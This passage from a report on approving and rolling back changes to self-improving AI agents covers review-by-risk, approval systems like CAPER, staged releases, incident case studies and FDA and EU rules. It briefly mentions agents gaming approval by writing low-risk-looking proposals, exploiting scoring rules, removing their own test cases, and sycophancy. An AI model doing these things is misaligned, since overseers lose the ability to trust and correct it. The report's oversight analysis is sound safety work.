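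Meta reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to fail anyway, so these rates don't measure how well it reviews. They do show that a company can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents.

As an example of what Meta's risk score can do, Adams and colleagues describe flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 2% of the refund agent's proposals were harmful and a score worked equally well on them, 12% of the flagged proposals would be harmful, compared with about 0.9% of the rest. A review costs $350 and would save an average of $3,600 on a flagged proposal but only $267 on any other, so under the cost rule only the flagged ones would be worth reviewing. For every 100 proposals, reviewing the ten flagged ones would bring a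 net gain of $32,500, compared with $25,000 for reviewing them all.

Vercel found that sorting also changed how people reviewed. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But reviewers rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes before and after sorting began. The only rollback that involved an incident reversed a change that the classifier had flagged as high risk and a person had approved.

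### Autonomy earned on evidence

A new kind of change may need less review as it becomes familiar. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, advises teams to widen an agent's autonomy in stages. At first the agent only suggests changes, then it acts with approval, and finally it runs alone within limits while people handle exceptions. Before each step, the team sets a success rate that the agent must reach over enough cases. If the agent has reached that rate but its autonomy has not widened, the team should regularly ask why.

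The number of harmless changes needed before dropping review depends on how large a loss a bad change could cause. If none of *n* changes is harmful, the true rate of harmful changes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. In the refund example, review costs more than it saves once *p* falls below about 1.2%. Showing that would take about 260 harmless changes in a row, or 32 days at eight proposals a day. If the loss were $5 million, *p* would have to fall below about 0.012%, which would take almost 26,000 harmless changes and more than 3,000 days to show. A good track record can therefore justify letting an agent make small, frequent changes without review, but in practice it can never justify this for changes that could cause a disaster.

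Evidence that an agent can review code reliably also goes out of date when the agent changes. According to Stark, an agent at the software company Ona can approve low-risk code by itself, but replacing the AI model behind it counts as a material change to the policy. A named executive must approve that change and any edit to the review prompt or criteria.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) automates the decision about when a coding agent should ask a developer for approval. It learns from the developer's past approvals and denials, and enforces fixed rules separately. The developer can withdraw trust in one area without resetting the rest. In a small test with invented approval histories, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a cautious developer would have wanted to see. Claude Code, given the developer's wishes in an instruction file, asked about two of them.

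People can approve a request without reviewing it carefully. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer interruptions if they approve at least 90% of requests, and Claude Code's users approve 97%. Hedwig also tracks how carefully a developer reviews requests, which may help. Without a check like this, an agent would treat approvals given out of fatigue as a reason to act more freely.

### Judging a change by its consequences

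Sorting by description fails when a change does more than its text suggests, as with the setup.py command described earlier.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off network access, runs the command and records what it does. It condenses this record into a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. A separate AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the results. Otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

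The researchers tested CAPER on 682 development tasks with a hidden danger, and on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
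| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With the best of the six existing systems, harm still occurred in 35.3% of the 102 tasks. Much of CAPER's advantage came from observing the effects of commands. Without the report, the same AI approver allowed harm in 17.6% of the tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the approver received a model's predictions instead of observed effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. An approver that can't see what a command does has to either risk allowing harm or block many safe commands.

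CAPER covers only shell commands. It observes each one once, so a malicious program could detect the test environment and avoid doing harm there. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this. A weaker approver model allowed slightly more harm with the report (33.3%) than without it (25.5%).

The nearest equivalent for persistent updates is replaying old cases, but that can't show how customers will respond to the change. If the agent started paying small claims automatically, some people might split a large claim into several small ones, and replaying last month's claims wouldn't reveal that.

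### Five changes to the refund agent

The table applies the cost rule to five changes. In each case the catch rate is 60%, the review costs $50 and the wait is three days. The other figures are invented.

| Proposed change | *p* | *L* | *b* | Review saves | Review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use friendlier wording in refund emails | 5% | $200 | $5 | $6 | $65 |
| Save a note that a cracked lid counts as damage | 2% | $1,000 | $20 | $12 | $110 |
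| Refund in full whenever a customer mentions damage | 30% | $20,000 | $100 | $3,600 | $350 |
| Pay all claims under $50 without review | 10% | $200,000 | $300 | $12,000 | $950 |
| Let the agent remove cases from its own tests | 5% | $1 million | $10 | $30,000 | $80 |

The first two changes can take effect after automated tests, because they are easy to undo and a mistake would do little harm. The email wording is one of them even though it reaches every customer, so reach alone is a poor reason to involve a person.

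Someone who handles returns should review the third. The fourth needs both the refund policy owner's review and a limited trial, because its harms may be delayed, like the chargebacks in Floyd's example. The agent should not be able to make the last change at all. If the tests do need to change, a person can propose it.

Giga's *Self-Improving AI Agents With Human Approval*, a guide from a vendor of customer-support agents, divides changes in much the same way. An accountable owner approves changes to policy, permissions and payments, while the system may try low-risk changes automatically on limited traffic.

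In every row, the larger figure is at least nine times the smaller, so an estimate of *p* that was wrong by a factor of five would not change any of the decisions. Rough guesses are therefore often good enough, and a team can save careful estimates for cases as close as the original, where the figures were $600 and $350.

### Every change or only the exceptions

Bansal wants every change reviewed, and a good argument for this is that persistent updates are much rarer than actions, so a team may be able to review them all. Updates also accumulate, and a system that sorts them one at a time could label two as low risk even if they are unsafe together, like Zhang and colleagues' pairs. Sorting can also misjudge a single change. Vercel's classifier flags 93% of changes that affect data integrity, so the other 7% could merge without human review. An agent that benefits from automatic approval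 might also learn to write proposals that look low-risk, as agents in Ganesan's experiments learned to exploit scoring rules.

Some companies instead want people to set the direction and handle exceptions. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a product with no manually written code, and sums up the approach as "Humans steer. Agents execute." Intercom, a customer-service company, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that more than 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases merge without a human reviewer. It argues that speed makes software safer by keeping releases small. Vercel calls its old mandatory review "theater" because about half of the approvals came without a comment. GitLab says that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none.

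A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it, since good code may not need any. Most of this evidence also comes from software companies with extensive tests and quick ways to reverse a release, so it may not apply to a retailer that can't easily recover a refund from a customer.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different volumes in mind. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day. At five minutes each, reading a day's changes would take people about 2,100 hours, or a full working day for 260 reviewers. Salesforce's workflow runs only weekly and often changes nothing, so reviewing every change there takes very little time, and Sechdeva's aim of eventually making the human reviewer optional would save hardly any. The refund agent, with eight proposals a day, falls between the two. Its team could reasonably have a person read every change to policies,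 permissions and tests, and let notes about cracked lids through without review.

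## Releasing changes gradually and undoing them

A team that accepts the note about cracked lids without review is relying on being able to withdraw it later. Staged release limits how many people a bad change reaches, and rollback restores the earlier version. Both are also useful for reviewed changes, since reviewers miss things.

### Versions, first users and stop signals

A team can restore an old version of an agent only if it saved every part of that version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a release can include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies. If the refund agent's new rule was released with a new permission to pay claims, deleting the rule would leave the permission in place.

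*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose instructions a program rewrites, usually every week, by combining and altering the versions that score best. The agent carries nothing from one conversation to the next except through saved versions that have passed tests. When help articles change, searches move to a new snapshot, and the old one stays available. LinkedIn also keeps a pool of known safe content. When a search index became polluted and would have taken hours to rebuild, the team sent queries to that pool and recovered in minutes.

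LinkedIn tries new ways of working in new, low-traffic workflows before extending them to busy ones. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes another assistant that began by replaying requests while the previous system still answered users. It then took a small share of live traffic and expanded by region and language.

A person can also approve a change partway through its release. *An agent that ships new versions of itself* (Radha, 2026), a vendor's guide, gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. A second agent reads its mistakes and writes new instructions, which run as a separate version on 5% of tickets. A program compares the two versions' failure rates and raises the new version's share in steps, but a person must agree before it handles most tickets. That person can look at results from real tickets, which a reviewer can't do before release.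 The comparison works only if someone or something keeps correcting the wrong labels.

There are reasons to stop a trial besides failure rates. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back after alerts about leaked data or unusual patterns of tool calls. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, says the team should fix the criteria in advance and name someone with the authority to stop the trial. The agent must not change itself during the trial, or the version in use will no longer be the one that passed the tests. This advice is sensible, but Lonkar hasn't tried the scheme on a real agent.

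### How long a fault can stay hidden

Suppose a fault strikes one conversation in *n*. The chance that it doesn't appear in *k* conversations is (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*, or roughly e^(−*k*/*n*). This falls to 5% when *k* is about 3*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault at least once, a team therefore needs about 3,000 conversations. If the refund agent has 500 conversations a day, the wait depends on the size of the release:

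| Share on the new version | Conversations a day | Days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 600 |
| 5% | 25 | 120 |
| 10% | 50 | 60 |
| 50% | 250 | 12 |
| 100% | 500 | 6 |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund agent, that means 25 to 100 conversations and a 2.5% to 9.5% chance of seeing the fault. A service with a million conversations a day would test the prompt on at least 50,000, and the fault would almost certainly appear. In a two-week experiment at LinkedIn, Wang and colleagues gave half of the users the new system, which handled 45,669 conversations about product questions. That many conversations give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one of every 15,000 conversations.

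The share of these conversations that ended without a human agent rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. But the older system also had a different search method, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the agent's rewritten instructions.

Releasing a good change slowly loses money. In the earlier cost example, a refund rule was worth $100 a day, and reviewing it cost $350, including a three-day wait. Holding that rule at 5% for 120 days would lose 95% of its value, or $11,400. The team could instead spend a day at 5% and a day at 25%, then release the rule to everyone. The rule would reach 3,000 conversations in about eight days, and the team would probably notice a very common fault on the first day.

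A small release reduces the number of customers harmed by a rare fault when the harm comes to light late. In the example from Floyd, chargebacks were climbing three weeks after release. In that time, a full release would have covered 10,500 conversations, with about ten failures at a rate of one in 1,000. A 5% release would have covered 525 conversations, with a 41% chance of at least one failure. If the team recognised every failure immediately and stopped at the first one, a small release would only delay the harm, because one customer would suffer in either case.

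The team could avoid this trade-off by running the new version in shadow mode, where it drafts answers to live requests but nobody receives them. Shadow mode could cover all 500 conversations a day, so the team would need only six days and expose no customers. Lonkar suggests it for agents that can alter records or trigger outside actions. However, shadow mode can't show how customers would respond, and it can't lead to chargebacks because it pays no refunds.

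The 3*n* rule also assumes that one failure is enough to reveal the fault. If the old agent already makes the same mistake sometimes, the team has to compare failure rates, which takes far longer. It would need about 2,400 conversations on the new version, or 95 days at a 5% share, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% by the usual statistical standard. Customers' requests may change during that time, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that such shifts make live comparisons of machine-learning models harder to interpret. Running both versions over the same period helps, because a shift such as a holiday rush then affects both.

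Exposing a change to more users does not reveal a problem that nobody measures. OpenAI first released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small number of users, and the update looked good in that trial.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a file describing new attack techniques to look for, and the file made the machines crash. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

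The file had passed an automated check. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for files of this type listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The validator also assumed there would be 21. The mismatch had done no harm before because earlier files and the test files accepted any value for the last input. The new file required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

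According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on the validator, on a stress test from March, and on four earlier successful releases. None of those releases had used the 21st input, the part that failed, so their success was no evidence that it would work.

CrowdStrike already released the program in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage the files, although they changed what the program did. It classed them as configuration data rather than code and designed them to respond quickly to new threats. A team could easily make the same distinction between an agent's code and its memory, and stage only the code.

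Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its list. It also began testing each new file individually and releasing files to successively larger groups, pausing after each step to collect data. Customers got more control over when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the additional release stages as complete by 6 August, less than three weeks after the crash. Even a very small first group would probably have exposed this fault, because machines crashed soon after loading the file.

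### Cloudflare's automatically generated file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its models estimates whether a visitor is a bot, using a file of features that a database query regenerates every five minutes. That makes 288 files a day, far too many for a person to review properly. Cloudflare sent each file to its whole network to respond quickly to new bots.

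On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a query to return duplicate rows. The file built from the query's results normally held about 60 features, and the software reading it had a limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the software failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

An automated test detected trouble three minutes after the first errors, but diagnosis took much longer. Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which made the team suspect an attack. Staging the permission change made the fault harder to recognise, and Cloudflare had not staged the file that spread it. The team eventually blocked new files and restored an old one, and most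 traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC, three hours after the errors began.

On 5 December, another configuration change that went out all at once caused a shorter outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release configuration changes as gradually as the company already released software. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes in steps, monitors the network's health and rolls back automatically. For some services, free customers get changes first, so they bear more of the risk.

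Cloudflare's software now also keeps the last working configuration if it can't read a new one. That would have prevented the November failure without anyone having to diagnose the problem. This safeguard wouldn't stop a bad refund rule, because an agent can still read it.

Rollback also depends on staff being able to reach the controls. During the outages, Cloudflare's own security systems blocked some staff from using the tools they needed. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026.

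### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring an old version can prevent further damage, but it doesn't repair the damage already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. Many machines that already had it were stuck restarting. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Cloudflare had a similar problem in February 2026, while it was working on the safety programme that followed its earlier outages. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task meant to remove customers' internet addresses on request. A faulty query returned every address block in the service instead of only those awaiting removal, and the task began deleting them. It worked through the blocks one at a time, so it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of the 4,306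 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Restoring them took over four more hours, partly because the task had also deleted some of the settings that connected the blocks to Cloudflare's services.

Cloudflare could at least rebuild its own settings, but a team can't take back a message a customer has read or data someone has copied. Recovering money from a customer takes a separate process that may fail. Lonkar recommends identifying such actions before the trial and controlling them more strictly. For example, the refund agent could draft refunds under the new rule while a person releases the money. This brings back approval of individual actions, but only for the small share of customers in the trial.

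The team should also practise rolling back changes before it has to, because an old set of instructions may call a tool that no longer exists or expect notes in a format that the newer version has changed.

### Lessons built on a withdrawn lesson

Suppose the refund agent adopts the rule "refund in full whenever a customer mentions damage" and later notices that asking for photos never changes its decision, so it saves a second lesson not to ask for photos. The team then withdraws the first rule, but the second stays in memory and makes the agent worse at judging damage than it was at the start.

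*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory that records what each entry came from. In the paper's example, a support agent believes that an order qualifies for a refund. If that belief turns out to be wrong, the system revokes other beliefs derived from it and sets aside any summaries until it can rebuild them. If the agent has already paid the refund, the system can only log it as an irreversible effect. To make this less likely, the system blocks the refund while the belief is provisional.

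*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also withdraws everything that depends on a bad entry, then restores only what the remaining evidence supports. In tests, systems that didn't trace these dependencies had between 69.8% and 94.3% exposure to invalid memories, while MEMOREPAIR had zero. That result required a complete record of what had influenced what. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that summaries often destroy this record. If the agent had merged 40 lessons into one page of advice, nobody could tell which sentences came from the bad lesson.

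Undoing a change also requires keeping the old version. *MoM* (2026) tested this by giving an agent a fact, replacing it with a false one and then announcing that the replacement was a mistake, without repeating the original. The agent always recovered the original when its memory kept earlier versions of each entry, and never did when the memory overwrote them. With a memory that simply stored all the text, it recovered the original in about 98% of cases when the correction came straight after the false update, and in 92% when 32 other events came in between. The failure after overwriting was inevitable because the original appeared nowhere else, but it is still a good reason not to let an agent overwrite its notes.

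Keeping old entries creates the opposite risk, that the agent finds and follows a revoked one. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) proposes placing a guard between the agent and its memory. The guard checks each entry as the agent reads it and withholds those it can tell are revoked.

### Replaying and branching a run

An event log can help a team find out what a change did. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records every model response, tool call and rule change in order and never edits earlier entries. It computes the agent's current state by processing the log from the beginning. To replay a run, it reuses the logged responses instead of calling the model again, so the same log always produces the same state.

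A team can also branch a run. ActiveGraph copies the log up to a chosen event, applies a change and lets the agent continue from there. If someone changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the branch reuses the first 149 steps and needs new model calls only from step 150 onward. ActiveGraph then lists the differences between the two runs.

Nakajima proposes using branching and replay for self-improvement. When the agent suggests a new rule, the team would branch the run at that point, apply the rule in the branch and compare the results. If the rule later caused trouble, the team could replay the run as it was before the change. The paper doesn't test this proposal or present a self-improving agent.

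A single comparison could easily mislead, because the model's answers after the branch point are new and may differ by chance. The team would need several branches with the rule and several without it. Also, if the new rule leads the refund agent to ask for a photo, the log won't contain the customer's reply, because the customer never received that question.

Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, later checked ActiveGraph's claims against 5,540 logs. Nakajima could rebuild the agent's state at all 317,296 possible cut points in the logs. But 11% of these points fell between a request to a model and its answer, so a branch couldn't safely continue from there. Another 38% were usable only if the branch reused a recorded answer from the log instead of repeating the call.

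Nakajima also examined 121 actual branches and found that the copied events matched the originals. None of the branches went back past an action that had affected the outside world, so they provide no evidence about the hardest case. For example, if the original run had already refunded a customer, a branch from before the refund would start with a log that didn't include it, and an agent continuing live from there might refund the customer again.

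## Regulations that approve future changes in advance

The maker of a medical device often can't release a significant change as soon as its own team agrees, because the law may require a regulator to authorise it first. If the device contains a model that improves every few months, each significant update may have to wait for the regulator's review as well as the maker's own. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that such a bottleneck could keep improvements from patients.

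Some laws now let a company get approval once for a range of future changes, along with the method for making and testing them. Changes within that range then need no new approval. Even a narrow range can help. In the earlier queue example, where the average wait was 6.25 days, a range that covered just one proposal in ten would cut the wait for the rest to about 0.9 days. If it covered half, the wait would be 0.2 days.

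### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with certain devices. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the 2025 version keeps them.

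The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining the model on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The description also covers how often the device will change, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or a program will apply the updates.

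In the modification protocol, the maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update to users. The protocol links each planned change to a test and sets the pass mark in advance. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks.

A maker that releases a change that missed its pass mark is no longer following the plan. The law would then generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan usually takes a new application, so a company can't just lower the pass mark after a disappointing result. Tayebati and colleagues' harness protects its tests from the agent for the same reason.

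Under the plan, the regulator no longer approves each change, but quality rules still require the maker to review and approve changes to a device's design. It is less clear how this requirement fits with updates that a program applies automatically. The FDA is willing to consider plans for such updates, but it suggests that makers set boundaries on them and discuss them with the agency early.

### A lung test that changed under its plan

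Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that IMVARIA made under its plan.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

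Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, whose diagnoses came from a panel of doctors and, for 95% of them, a surgical tissue sample. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

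To pass, version 2 had to be "non-inferior", which meant showing that neither rate had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. It passed easily. For patients with the disease, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better.

That result doesn't show that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the counts imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. In patients with near-normal lung capacity, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. The plan therefore allowed a change that is probably harmless and may be slightly useful. That standard is sensible for a change with a sound rationale, but PACE is stricter and accepts only changes that have shown an improvement.

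A 10-point margin could let performance fall further over several updates. If each new version had to be non-inferior only to the one before it, and each was actually three points worse, most would probably pass. After five such updates, the share of cases found would have dropped from 41% to 26%. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by also requiring each version to meet the original device's targets of finding more than 30% of cases and correctly ruling out the disease in more than 80% of patients who don't have it.

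A bigger weakness is that the patients are the same 300 whose data supported the authorisation of version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, argue that reusing them is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each update, and they are surely right. But if the company tests many versions on the same patients, some will pass by luck.

### How many makers use the plans

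Most makers of AI devices do not have a predetermined change control plan. Of the 168 devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they also found that most makers were not using plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

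Some makers may have little to gain from advance approval because they plan no significant changes, and minor changes don't need a new application. Others may find it easier to apply when a change is ready than to specify the change and its tests years ahead. The final guidance also came out in December 2024, too late to affect most of the devices in the 2024 count.

We also can't tell from these counts whether devices with plans improve faster or fail less often. The Fibresolve study, for example, didn't measure how much time the plan saved. Evidence on AI devices in general is thin too. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 US authorisations by June 2026. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 of them,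 which found that researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. It is hard to tell whether an update has made a device help patients more if nobody knows how much it helped them before.

The FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* nevertheless proposes similar plans for devices in general.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change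 at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider therefore sets its own range of future changes, and an outside authority may not examine that range until something has gone wrong.

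Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. For example, a lending agent might decline most applicants from one district. It would then have no data on whether they would have repaid, and would keep declining them because its records contained few good loans from there. The agent that learned to win high ratings with refunds, in Shao and colleagues' simulation, was in a similar loop, although a retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

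Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. None of these articles requires a person to approve each thing a system learns.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of all three provisions alone but postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late:

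| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 14 and 15 apply from the current dates. Article 43 was not postponed, but it has little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. So there is no experience yet of how well these provisions work.

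Most systems released before the relevant new date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, including good ones. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to an agent whose design stays the same while its memory fills with new rules, even though the agent could behave very differently after a year.

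The amendments do address feedback loops in one respect. They let providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The lending agent's provider could use such data to check whether the agent was excluding one ethnic group.

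### Model changes at US banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the supervisors' 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use to estimate things such as credit losses, on 17 April 2026. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the same change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Many descriptions of US banking rules still refer to SR 11-7.

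The new guidance has no equivalent of the FDA's plan, because supervisors don't authorise each model. A bank validates its own models, generally before it first uses them. How often it revalidates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. This is another way to avoid a harmful delay, and it suits changes the bank couldn't have foreseen. For the refund agent, it would mean releasing an urgent repair with a low cap on refunds while the reviewer finished checking it.

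Banks should also assess the combined risk of models that interact or rely on the same data. Doing so would help with unsafe combinations like those Zhang and colleagues found among agents' updates.

However, the guidance is not enforceable. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly, and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls.

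If a bank's agent wrote itself a fixed rule for declining loans, the guidance would not cover the agent, because it is agentic. It might not cover the rule either, because the Federal Reserve does not count rule-based software as a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. This gap may close, as the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says that the agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

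### When an agent leaves the approved range

Advance approval works best when the developer knows what the next change will be. IMVARIA, for example, knew it wanted to add three facts about each patient. A self-improving agent is useful largely because it finds changes that nobody had thought of, which makes the range of its possible changes much harder to describe.

The refund agent could have a plan like the FDA's. The description would let the agent save notes about which kinds of harm count as damage. The protocol would replay 40 old claims and reject any note that makes a result worse. The impact assessment would identify refunds for undamaged goods as the main risk, and the plan would cap automatic refunds at $200 each.

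The note that a cracked lid counts as damage is inside this range, so it could take effect after the tests. A rule to pay all claims under $50 without review is outside, so it would go to a person. A rule to "refund in full whenever a customer mentions damage" is harder to classify. The agent could present it as a note about what counts as damage, but it also changes the remedy and would refund the customer with the dented kettle box. Someone or something has to decide whether a proposal is inside the range, and that decision is itself an approval gate. A program can make the decision, as in Soni's system, but this is easier for a number, such as a risk threshold, than for a sentence about damage.

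A narrow range of pre-approved changes would send most of the agent's best ideas back to the review queue. A broad one, such as "the agent may improve its refund instructions", would let nearly everything through, leaving the tests as the only protection. The FDA asks for specific changes that the maker can verify, so it would probably not accept such a vague description. But a broad description might be reasonable for an agent with excellent tests, in which case the regulator would in effect be approving the automated gate instead of the changes.

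An agent could also leave the intended range gradually. Fifty notes might each add one plausible kind of damage and pass their tests, until customers could get a full refund for creased wrapping paper. This is less of a problem with a plan like Fibresolve's, which specified a single change. An agent's plan would need a limit on the total effect of its changes, such as suspending automatic approval if the share of claims that end in a full refund rises from 20% to more than 25%. Such a limit can be set without predicting the agent's rules. It would catch a general increase in full refunds, but not a rule that refunded the wrong customers and refused the right ones in equal numbers.

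### Whether a duty of oversight protects anyone

When a change falls outside the range approved in advance, the decision goes back to a person, who may be blamed if it turns out badly. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little power to control.

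Ben Green applies a similar criticism to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect. The requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use and draws attention away from the people who chose the system.

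Article 14 seems open to this objection. It calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but most students in Skitka's flight experiment followed bad advice even though they knew the aid could be wrong. A bank could train its reviewer about automation bias, have them review 60 proposed lending rules, and point to their signature if one turned out to be discriminatory.

However, the Act's duties fall on the provider and the deployer, and it does not make the reviewer legally responsible. The blame would shift within the company or in the newspapers more than under the Act.

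Defenders of a legal duty can also reply that it can require more than a person in the loop. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to give oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank's reviewer, who has 60 rules waiting and perhaps no power to delay a release, arguably lacks both the authority and the support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires in most cases that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

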